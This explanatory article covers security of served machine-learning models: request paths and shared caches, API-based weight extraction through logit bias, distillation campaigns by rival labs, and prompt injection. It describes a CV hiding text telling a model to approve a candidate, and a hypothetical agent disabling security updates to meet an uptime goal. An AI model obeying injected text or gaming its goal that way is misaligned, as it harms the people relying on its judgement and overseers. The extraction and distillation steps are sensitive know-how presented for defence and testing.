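# Security of Served Machine-Learning Models: Extraction Through the API, Shared Hardware and Testing When Outputs Vary

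## What changes when the software being served is a learned model

A served model is a trained machine-learning model that answers customers' requests over a network. Chatbots, coding assistants and many business applications work this way. The provider runs the model on its own or rented machines, and customers' programs send requests and receive outputs through an interface called an API. Above all, the provider guards the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid to train it. Confidential text in customers' requests is also at risk, as is any personal or licensed material in the training data. People who build on the service also need to know that the model they are using today is the one that was tested.

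Protecting a served model draws on both ordinary computer security, which covers access control, encryption and the isolation of machines, and adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks that exploit the statistical nature of learned models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on the model and leaves attacks on the underlying platform to conventional taxonomies. An attacker has no reason to keep to one kind of attack, and a single request passes between the platform and the model several times.

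### The path of one request

Suppose a travel company runs a booking assistant on a provider's language model, and a traveller types "Can I move my flight to Friday?" The company's program puts a system prompt before the question, which is a set of fixed instructions, usually the same for every user, that set the task and rules. The program sends the combined text to the API, with settings such as the maximum reply length.

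The server splits the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes and produces. Wu, Zhang and colleagues note in *I Know What You Asked* that providers publish their tokenisers, the programs that do the splitting, because they bill by the token. An attacker therefore knows how the server will split any text.

The request then joins a queue. Models run on accelerators, chips built for parallel arithmetic such as GPUs, and a single request would leave most of the chip idle. A scheduler therefore groups requests, usually from different customers, into a batch that the accelerator processes together. In static batching, a new request waits until the whole current batch has finished, whereas in continuous batching it joins as soon as there is memory for it. Larger batches increase the machine's total output but slow down each reply.

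The next step is the forward pass, in which the accelerator turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these through the model's layers, combining them with the weights. In the first phase, prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the reply. In the second, decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each dependent on all the text before it. To avoid repeating work, the server stores intermediate results for every token in the key-value (KV) cache. Wu and colleagues put the cache's size at roughly 1 MB per token. On an accelerator with 80 GB of memory, a model of 13 billion weights at two bytes each fills 26 GB, which leaves room for at most 54,000 tokens, shared among all the customers in the batch.

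Each pass ends in logits, the raw scores that the model gives each possible next token. The server converts them into probabilities with this formula:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum is over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the server draws the next token. With three candidates whose logits are 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first probability to about 87%. The server then draws one token at random with these probabilities, a step called sampling. At temperature 0 it always takes the token with the highest logit. Even then, two identical requests can receive different replies, because the make-up of the batch can change how the accelerator rounds its arithmetic.

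The server appends the chosen token to the text and runs another pass, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Most chat services stream the reply, sending each token to the customer as soon as it is generated. The time to first token depends on the wait in the queue and the length of the prefill.

After answering a request, the server keeps the intermediate results in a prefix cache so that it can skip recomputing any opening text that a later request shares. When the next traveller asks about baggage, the company's system prompt is unchanged, so the server only has to process the new question. The shared text must match continuously from the first token, because each stored result depends on everything before it. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, cite savings of up to 90% in cost and 85% in delay for long prompts with the caching feature of Anthropic's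 Claude models. Some services also run a semantic cache, which returns a stored answer when a new question is only similar in meaning to an old one.

### How far ordinary security practice carries

Much of this path is familiar to security engineers, and official guidance treats it that way. In May 2026 six agencies from five countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It advises organisations to handle AI security within their existing frameworks because AI systems run on software, hardware and networks like any other IT. NIST likewise drafted its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) as an extension of its general framework. At a NIST workshop, Victoria Pillitteri called AI systems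 in many ways "just smart software, fancy software with a little bit extra", according to OODA Loop's *NIST’s AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries*.

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance released in March 2026 by New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) and several partners, describes the supply chain risks of AI as unique. However, NCSC-NZ and its partners found that most hardware risks mirror those of conventional systems, and they recommend the conventional remedies of signed drivers and firmware, verified boot and separate management networks.

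Vassilev and colleagues disagree about the model itself, holding that its statistical, data-based nature opens routes of attack beyond those that traditional software faces. The two views are compatible because they describe different components. A stolen administrator password does the same damage on a model server as on a mail server, and the same controls prevent it. The "little bit extra" is the learned function, where four habits of ordinary software security stop working.

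### Correct answers give the asset away

A served model computes every answer from its weights, so every answer carries some information about them. A web shop with no bugs, by contrast, discloses only what its developers chose to display. A customer who collects enough of a model's answers can work backwards to recover its weights or behaviour, which is called model extraction. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first demonstrations to attacks on commercial prediction services that ran logistic regressions, decision trees and neural networks.

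The same taxonomy cites proofs that a thief cannot in general recover an exact copy of a model, and that even building a functionally equivalent one is in general computationally prohibitive. But a competitor seldom needs a model that matches the original on every input. One that does the paid work about as well is enough, and a competitor can produce it by training a model on the original's answers, which engineers call distillation.

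Training data can also leak through the API. NCSC-NZ and its partners warn that an adversary may be able to tell whether a particular record was in the training set, or extract some of the set's content, even when the model no longer has access to the original data.

No patch can close this channel, because the service exists to answer queries. A provider can narrow it by returning text without probabilities, limiting the number of queries, or looking for suspicious patterns among them. Vassilev and colleagues caution that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around query limits and detection. Differential privacy, the best-founded protection for training data, does not help against model extraction because it bounds what an attacker can learn about one training record but does not protect the model itself.

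### Nobody can write down the right output

Testers of conventional software compare what a program does with what its specification requires. Nobody can write such a specification for a language model, because it would have to state the acceptable replies to every possible input. Developers instead set the model's behaviour through training examples and instructions, which leave most cases unspecified. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, told to maximise a system's uptime. The agent might disable security updates to avoid reboots, which would meet the stated goal but defeat its purpose.

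The gap is clearest in prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will process. For example, a recruiter's system might ask a model to score CVs, and one CV might contain invisible text telling the model to approve the candidate. Web developers have dealt with a similar attack, SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. They solved this with parameterised queries, which force the database to treat the input as data whatever it contains.

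In the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues that comparing the two attacks is misleading. A language model has no separate channel for data; it receives one sequence of tokens and computes the next token. Training a model to favour its operator's instructions, or marking outside text as data, makes attacks harder but doesn't create a boundary between instructions and data, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. David C would use ordinary deterministic code outside the model to restrict what the system can do. One rule he finds attractive is that whenever the model processes someone's text, its privileges are lowered to that person's.

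Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms so far have no information-theoretic security proofs, so developers adopt defences because they appear to work. They also cite a theorem that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. The theorem does not establish how long an attacker must search for that prompt, so making the search harder is still worthwhile.

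### Strangers share the machine

Cloud customers have always shared machines, and Song and colleagues compare the leaks this causes in language-model services with older ones in traditional systems. Language-model services take the sharing much further, down to single tokens, and depend on it for speed. SGLang, an open-source serving framework that Wu and colleagues examined, even moves requests that match cached text ahead of others in the queue. How long one customer waits then depends on what other customers have recently asked, and the wait can reveal their prompts.

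A provider could give each customer a private accelerator and an empty cache, but it would then pay for idle chips and for repeatedly processing the same system prompts. Arrangements between this and full sharing, such as partitioning one GPU among several customers, trade some efficiency for some isolation.

### One pass does not predict the next run

A deterministic program that passes a test will pass it again under the same conditions, but a model that samples its outputs may not. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that AI agents may act differently on prompts that appear identical, because of randomness in the model, variation in the surrounding context, or changes in the environment. They add that unpredictable behaviour makes it hard to assess security risks fully before deployment.

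The arithmetic is short. Let p be the failure rate, the probability that a given request, sampled afresh, produces an unacceptable output. One try passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model produces a particular output with probability 0.001, a tester who tries once will miss it 999 times in 1,000. Over 1,000 independent tries, the output appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 0.63. A busy service can receive that many similar requests in minutes.

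The formula holds for one request with one value of p, so an average failure rate over many different prompts can't be used as p. If half the prompts in a test always fail and half never do, the average failure rate is 0.5, yet a thousand repetitions will still leave half the prompts without a failure. Real test sets usually fall between that case and one where every prompt fails at the same rate. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, when the US AI Safety Institute repeated its prompt-injection attacks on agents several times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

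The other difficulty is that p depends on the prompt, and an attacker will change the prompt in search of a higher p. NIST staff saw this with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model long since replaced. It withstood known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but attacks succeeded far more often once the testers developed new ones specifically for it.

### Attackers by position

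An attacker's options depend largely on which parts of the request path they can access. A paying customer can access only the API, including any settings and probabilities the provider offers. Through it, the customer can try to extract the weights, the training data, or the hidden reasoning, which is the working a model writes before its answer and that many providers withhold or only summarise.

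A co-tenant is a customer whose requests run on the same hardware as the victim's. Becoming one takes no special access. Wu and colleagues describe an attacker who is an ordinary user and knows the default rules of the serving software. Song and colleagues add a case in which the attacker signs up for the same application as the victim. The application's developer typically sends all its users' requests to the provider under one API key, so the provider sees the attacker and the victim as a single customer.

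A network observer, at an internet provider or on a shared office connection, can't read the encrypted traffic but can see the timing and size of a streamed reply. The insider or intruder on the serving machines is the most dangerous of the four, because those machines hold the weights and, in most services, the customers' text in readable form.

| Position | What the attacker can reach | Asset at stake |
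|---|---|---|
| Paying customer | Prompts, replies, settings, and token probabilities where the API returns them | Weights and behaviour of the model, training data, hidden reasoning |
| Co-tenant on the same hardware | Own response times, shared caches, shared parts of the accelerator | Other customers' prompts, system prompts, correctness of their results |
| Observer of the network | Timing and size of encrypted packets | Content or topic of customers' conversations |
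| Insider or intruder on the serving machines | Weight files, accelerator memory, logs, the choice of model to load | Weights, all customer text, integrity of the model in service |

This table does not include the author of the doctored CV, who needs no account and no place on the path because the victim's own request delivers the hostile text to the model. Vassilev and colleagues list this ability separately, as control over resources that the model takes in while running.

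An attacker's position can also change during an attack. A customer starts with what the taxonomy calls black-box access, which means they can query the model but don't know its internals. If they extract the weights, they can move on to white-box methods, which require full knowledge of the model, and prepare them on private hardware, where the provider has no logs.

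## Limiting what output probabilities reveal about the weights

How much of a model a customer can recover through the API depends on the kind of model and on the numbers that come back with each answer. The easiest target is a logistic regression, which takes a list of numbers describing, say, a loan applicant and returns the probability that the applicant will repay. As Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed, a customer can recover every weight of such a model with school algebra. With d inputs, the model computes

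p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

where x is the list of inputs, w holds one weight for each input, and b is a constant. A customer who sees p can undo the curve by taking the log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

Each query therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries with independent inputs are enough to solve for all of them.

For example, a model with d = 2 might have secret weights 2 and −1 and a constant b = 0.5. The customer first sends (0, 0) and receives 0.6225, whose log-odds are 0.5, so b = 0.5. The input (1, 0) returns 0.9241, with log-odds of 2.5, so the first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. The input (0, 1) returns 0.3775, with log-odds of −0.5, so the second weight is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. Three queries are therefore enough to recover both weights and the constant.

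Tramèr and colleagues trained stand-in models on public data and extracted each two-class regression with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Each extraction would have cost less than $0.10 on Google's prediction service at the time. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training, so a larger training budget doesn't make a model of this kind more expensive to steal.

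They also extracted a small neural network with 2,225 unknowns. Its equations are not linear, but from the results of 11,125 queries a numerical solver produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. When the API returned only the predicted class, without probabilities, extraction took up to 100 times more queries but still reached over 99% agreement.

### The last layer of a language model

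A large language model has billions of weights and many non-linear steps, so nobody solves for all the weights from its outputs. But its final step is linear, and Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used that step to extract the first precise weights from commercial language models.

Just before it produces logits, the model has reduced the whole text to a hidden state h, a list of numbers whose length is the model's hidden width. It multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each entry of h:

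z = Wh

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. GPT-4's vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens, while the hidden widths of Meta's open LLaMA models ran from 4,096 to 8,192. A list of 100,000 logits can therefore vary in only a few thousand independent ways. If an attacker stacks the logits from many prompts side by side in a matrix Q, the rank of Q (the number of linearly independent columns) rises with each new prompt until it reaches the hidden width, and then stops.

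A toy model with four tokens and a width of 2 shows this. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might give:

| Hidden state (secret) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| (4, 3) | (4, 3, 7, 5) |

The third list of logits is the sum of the first two, and every later list will be a combination of them too. To find the width from the logits alone, the attacker runs a singular value decomposition, which factors Q as UΣVᵀ. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly the data vary in each independent direction. Here they are about 12.5, 2.9 and 0, so the width is 2, the number of non-zero values.

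On a real model, rounding turns the zeros into small numbers, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop instead. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models and found the width to within 1 for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 because the model uses only 757 of its 768 directions at its usual precision.

The same decomposition also gives the weights W up to an unknown invertible matrix G, since UΣ = WG. Further queries cannot determine G. In the toy model, if G has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), then WG has rows (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the first hidden state becomes G⁻¹h = (−1, 2). Their product is (1, 2, 3, 0), the same logits as in the table. The API shows only the product, and the earlier layers could equally well have produced the altered hidden state, so W and WG both fit every possible answer.

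Normalisation somewhat narrows the possible choices of G. Most language models rescale the hidden state just before the last layer, which puts it on a sphere, and W stretches that sphere into an ellipse, as *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes. Carlini and colleagues proved that this leaves only rotations undetermined in principle, but they had an efficient algorithm only for recovering W without that restriction on G. They also noted that providers often store weights in 4 or 8 bits, and only one choice of G would make every entry of W match an allowed value, though finding it is computationally hard in general.

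### How logit bias exposed the logits

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned full logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities, for the five most likely tokens. It also offered logit bias, a setting that let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely by adding a number to their logits.

Together, the logit bias and the top-five log-probabilities let an attacker recover every token's logit relative to a reference token. Within one reply, every log-probability equals its logit minus the same constant, so the difference between two log-probabilities is the difference between two logits. A large bias puts any four tokens in the top five alongside a fixed reference token. The attacker calculates the differences, subtracts the known bias, and repeats the process with the next four tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000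 requests per prompt. Finding the model's width takes far fewer requests per prompt because the attacker needs only slightly more tokens than the width.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on models available on 1 January 2024. They found hidden widths of 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage, and extracted the whole last layer of both for under $20. They also recovered the width of GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting its last layer would cost under $2,000 in queries for the instruct version and $8,000 for the chat version, but did not extract either.

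*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reported the same weakness. The singular values for GPT-3.5-turbo dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. The researchers guessed that the true width was 4,096, since designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted replies can only raise the measurement. They then inferred that the model had about 7 billion active parameters. This inference is much weaker, because models of the same width can differ in depth and in how many of their weights each token uses. They also showed that once an attacker has collected enough full outputs to span the space, each additional full output takes about 800 requests instead of 25,000. Similarly, the third logit in the toy model is always the sum of the first two, so an attacker can calculate it without querying it.

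The team warned providers in December 2023, according to its post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted the use of logit bias together with log-probabilities. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, and its models were not exposed.

These changes made the attack more expensive but did not end it. At temperature 0, a customer can raise the bias on a token until the model outputs it instead of the top token. The bias needed equals the gap between the two tokens' logits. A year later, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) described OpenAI's API as still allowing this kind of search.

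In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (October 2026) found that the chosen tokens reveal even a constant added to all the logits, which does not affect the probabilities. For example, logits of (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875) produce identical probabilities. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers doubles at every power of two, including 32. A bias of 2 raises the first logit to exactly 32 in the first case and to 31.875 in the second. Rounding then removes a tiny extra bias on the second token in the first case but not the second, so the chosen token can differ.

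Chen and Gong recovered a pair of logits exactly in at most 52 one-token queries, assuming that the range of the logits is known and that scores don't change between queries. An adaptive version of their method succeeded on all 128 test inputs in each of three open-source serving systems, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. They also extracted the full 512 × 64 last layer of a small model from token choices alone, up to multiplication by an invertible matrix. The server can hide the constant shared by all the logits by subtracting the largest logit before it adds the bias, but the differences between logits remain recoverable.

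### How far exact extraction reaches

The last layer holds a small share of a large model's weights. In the 65-billion-weight LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 8,192 entries, or about 0.4% of the total. The rank argument doesn't extend to the layers beneath it, because they contain non-linear steps and even one makes the argument fail. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, though its width is a clue to the model's size. A rival who wants the model's abilities can do better by distillation, which doesn't require probabilities.

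Researchers have recovered whole networks exactly, but only small ones. Most of this work attacks networks of ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is therefore made of straight pieces, with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. If a network computes 3 × max(0, 2x − 1), an attacker who moves x in small steps sees a slope of 0 up to x = 0.5 and a slope of 6 after it. The position of the kink gives the switching point, and the change in slope gives the product of the two weights. Together, these determine the network's output.

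In 2024 Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why such methods failed on commercial language models. These models take tokens as input, so an attacker cannot change the input in tiny steps. They also use activation functions other than ReLU, contain components such as attention and normalisation, are orders of magnitude larger, and return numbers of limited precision.

The choice of activation function now offers less protection. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, concluded that keeping the function secret or using a smooth one does not effectively prevent recovery of the weights. The evidence on depth is mixed. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Deep*, presented an end-to-end attack on deep ReLU networks. But Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*,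 recovered no neurons in the deepest hidden layer of their largest ReLU network, even with privileged access to gradients and internal values. With Leaky ReLU, which gives a small nonzero output for negative inputs, they recovered between 51 and 57 neurons.

Extraction attacks have also begun to work on attention, the component that mixes information between tokens. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies a simplified setting and claims no immediate implications. By August 2026, Wang, Lei and colleagues had an attack on attention with several heads, the parallel units that real models use (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models*).

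Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) have advanced furthest, in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*. A transformer block, the unit that language models repeat dozens of times, combines attention, normalisation and a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Zheng and colleagues first measure the combined effect of all the attention heads, then use it to isolate the feed-forward network, then separate the heads, and finally adjust everything to fit the block's outputs. Their largest block had just over a million parameters, and they needed less than half a query per parameter. The copy's outputs were within 1% of the original's even when the block ran in 16-bit arithmetic, whereas *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) had described the established attacks on ReLU networks as typically dependent on 64-bit precision.

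This attack needs far more access than a text API gives. The attacker must know the architecture, feed arbitrary lists of numbers directly into one block, and read the raw numbers that come out. An API customer can send only tokens and sees only the combined result of all the blocks. Zheng and colleagues mention a concurrent attack on small models of several layers, which needs the final internal state for every token and ran in 128-bit arithmetic. On present evidence, attackers therefore still cannot copy a whole commercial language model exactly through its text API. A provider that exposed intermediate values, for example by running some layers on customers' devices, would come much closer to giving attackers the access they need.

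### What each API setting costs

Removing logit bias is the most effective change. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without logit bias, although Carlini and colleagues warned that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings might also leak logits. Removing it would hurt honest customers, who use it to block unwanted words, keep output to a format, and adapt a model whose weights they can't change, as in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026). Replacing it with a block-list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of these uses and still stop the attack.

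If bias stays, withholding log-probabilities or returning fewer of them mainly makes the attack slower. Carlini and colleagues measured the difference:

| What the API returns | Bias allowed | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five highest log-probabilities | Any size | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Highest log-probability only | 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Chosen token only | Any size | 3.7 | 18.0 |

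For a model of width 4,096, finding the width takes about 4,096 × 4,096 logits. An attacker needs about 4 million queries to collect them if the API returns five log-probabilities per query, and about 62 million if it returns only tokens. Removing log-probabilities also stops customers from using them to send uncertain answers for human review or to check whether the provider has silently changed the model.

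Once the API no longer accepts logit bias, returning only the top few token probabilities hides most of the logit vector but much less about the model's behaviour. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) shows that the remaining uncertainty equals the total probability of the hidden tokens. If the probabilities of the five visible tokens add up to 0.98, any two distributions that fit the response differ by at most 0.02 in total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of tokens. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), the top 20 logits are enough to predict, better than chance, attributes not asked about in the query.

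Rounding is a weak defence for simple models. If the logistic regression above returned 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the customer would calculate weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a constant of 0.49, close to the true 2, −1 and 0.5. Extra queries would reduce the error. Rounding a language model's probabilities to two decimals would turn every value below 0.5% into zero, so users could no longer use them to compare rare words.

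Adding enough random noise to the logits would stop the attack, but it also makes the model less useful, and a customer can average out fresh noise by repeating the query. Carlini and colleagues suggest a less disruptive defense that disguises only the model's width. The provider adds extra columns to W and feeds them small random values. In their test, this made GPT-2 Small appear to be 1,024 wide instead of 768.

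Most services would do well to return a few log-probabilities calculated before any bias is applied, and to offer a block-list instead of free bias. A provider that needs free bias should subtract the largest logit first and accept that a customer who sends enough queries can still recover the differences between logits.

### Checking an API for the leak

A provider can test for the leak by checking the logits a customer recovers against the true logits on the server, without running the full attack.

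1. List every model version and endpoint with the settings it accepts, including old ones. OpenAI's API once returned log-probabilities for the tokens of the prompt as well as the reply, which made extraction cheaper until OpenAI removed the option.
2. Send a fixed prompt at temperature 0 and record the log-probabilities. Repeat it with a bias of 5 on the second-ranked token. If the gap between that token and an unbiased one moves by 5, customers can read the logit differences of any token they name.
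3. If the log-probabilities don't move, raise the bias until the chosen token changes. A threshold that stays the same on repetition means that the slower search works.
4. Recover a few hundred logit differences in this way and compare them with the server's own values. The number of requests per logit, multiplied by the square of the width, gives the price of learning the width. Multiplied by the width and the vocabulary size, it gives the price of the whole layer.

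To confirm the result, the provider can run a small model of known width behind the same serving software and, using only the public settings, collect slightly more logit vectors than that width. If the singular values drop sharply at the known width, the API exposes the last layer.

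## How rivals copy a model by training on its answers

A rival that cannot solve for a model's weights can still train its own model, called the surrogate, to answer as that model does. In the original form of distillation, the surrogate learns from the probabilities that the copied model, the teacher, gives every possible token. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, pointed out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (February 2026) that commercial APIs don't return all these probabilities. The rival has only the text of the teacher's answers, and trains the surrogate to predict that text one token at a time.

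This costs the rival less than it might seem. If the teacher gives token i the probability q_i and the surrogate gives it p_i, training on the full list minimises

−Σ_i q_i ln p_i

When the rival gets only text, the surrogate is trained to minimise −ln p_y, where y is the token the teacher produced. At temperature 1 the teacher produces token i with probability q_i, so the average of −ln p_y over many answers approaches the sum above. The training target is the same, but the rival needs more answers to average out the randomness in each one.

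### From questions to a trained surrogate

The rival starts by choosing queries. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026) that a typical set for this kind of training has around a million prompts, and that finding good prompts is often the hardest part. A rival can vary a template, ask the served model to invent tasks, or reuse real requests from its own customers. One example template in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. A single request like this looks ordinary, but Anthropic saw variations arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

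A program then sends the prompts and stores the answers, along with the model's hidden reasoning if the rival can access it. Before training on the answers, the rival can filter them by running generated code against tests, checking maths answers against known solutions, and removing refusals and duplicates. It can also ask each question several times and keep only the answers that pass, a method called rejection sampling. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, four independent tries produce at least one correct solution with probability 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%.

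In supervised training, the rival adjusts the surrogate's weights to make each token of the kept answers more likely. The rival has normally already trained the surrogate on a large body of general text, so the teacher's answers shape abilities that build on that earlier training.

The served model can also act as a grader for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The surrogate then trains on text it wrote itself and gets only the scores from the served model. For example, the surrogate might write four answers to one question, and the served model might score them 2, 5, 5 and 8 against a list of criteria. The average is 5, so training makes the answer that scored 8 more likely and the one that scored 2 less likely.

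Lambert doubts that this adds much, because grading during reinforcement learning is messy and the strongest models are too expensive to use for it. A rival can reduce the expense by copying the grader first. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for single answers from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then turned them into comparisons between answers without further queries. For example, ten scored answers to one question give up to 45 pairs. Their copies of the graders reached up to 73.3% accuracy on single scores and 87.0% on choosing the better of two answers. The researchers considered budgets of roughly 300 and 2,000 queries, far below the millions in the campaigns providers have reported.

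### Copying skill and copying manner

A surrogate can learn the teacher's style without its skill. Supervised training rewards any correct prediction of the next token, including the set phrases, layout and tone that recur in answers on every subject. According to Lambert, this is why some Chinese models call themselves Claude. This suggests that their training data included Claude's text, perhaps from the public web, but it doesn't show how well they can write software.

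To measure skill, a tester would give the surrogate new problems with checkable answers before and after training. The tester would also need to train a second surrogate on the same prompts with another teacher's answers. If both improve equally, the gain came from practising on those prompts and the choice of teacher didn't matter. That outcome is quite possible, since Lambert reports that open projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best. Some teachers' answers make the student worse.

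Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, states that in the company's own experiments, distillation could significantly improve coding, reasoning and work with software tools, using fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Anthropic also found that distillation can help a surrogate towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. That would be a transfer of skill, but Anthropic published no scores, sample sizes or comparison models, so nobody outside can work out the gain per example. Sun and colleagues publish figures, but these measure how often the copy agrees with the original judge, including where the judge is wrong.

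Safeguards are less likely to survive the copying. A rival that filters out refusals never shows the surrogate an example of one.

### The campaigns Anthropic disclosed

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed roughly four-fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax and under 1% to DeepSeek. It said all three companies were trying to copy Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding or tool use, and that DeepSeek also used Claude as a grader and asked it for politically safe versions of sensitive answers.

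The September report added more companies and much larger numbers:

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |
| Alibaba | | Over 151 million | May to July |
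| Zhipu (Z.ai) | | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

In July, DeepSeek was sending as many requests about every four hours as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. However, the number of requests differs from the number of training examples. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean reasoning it had already collected.

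According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way. It kept at least some of the exchanges for training, which gave it realistic prompts as well as answers. The practice also exposed its customers' confidential text, including live passwords and keys, to a company they did not know was involved.

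### Proxy networks and attribution

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs bought it from proxy services, also called transfer stations. These services open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen cards or stolen API keys, and spread requests across Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that resell it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' traffic with unrelated requests. When Anthropic bans an account, the service replaces it. Alibaba lost a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

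Some services also save their users' conversations with Claude and sell them. SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained on transcripts from such sellers. Anthropic believes that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company to collect transcripts. A lab that buys transcripts sends no queries of its own that the provider could trace.

Anthropic linked accounts to companies by comparing internet addresses, request metadata, and the servers involved. Other companies had sometimes seen the same actors on their platforms. The metadata led to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

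Together these signs are reasonably strong, but Anthropic hasn't published the logs or account records, so outsiders can't repeat the matching. Shared proxies also make mistakes possible, since some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts similar reports from other providers. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and had hidden behind third-party routers, and Google documented extraction attempts against Gemini. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all compete with the companies they accuse.

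Request logs seldom show what a lab did with the answers. SenseTime was an exception because it used Claude to write its distillation code and to launch and monitor training runs.

### The US advisory and its dates

The US government took up the accusation in an April 2026 memo to federal agencies, which described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), and said the Chinese government was likely aware. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and recommended defences including subtly altering the answers sent to suspected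 copiers.

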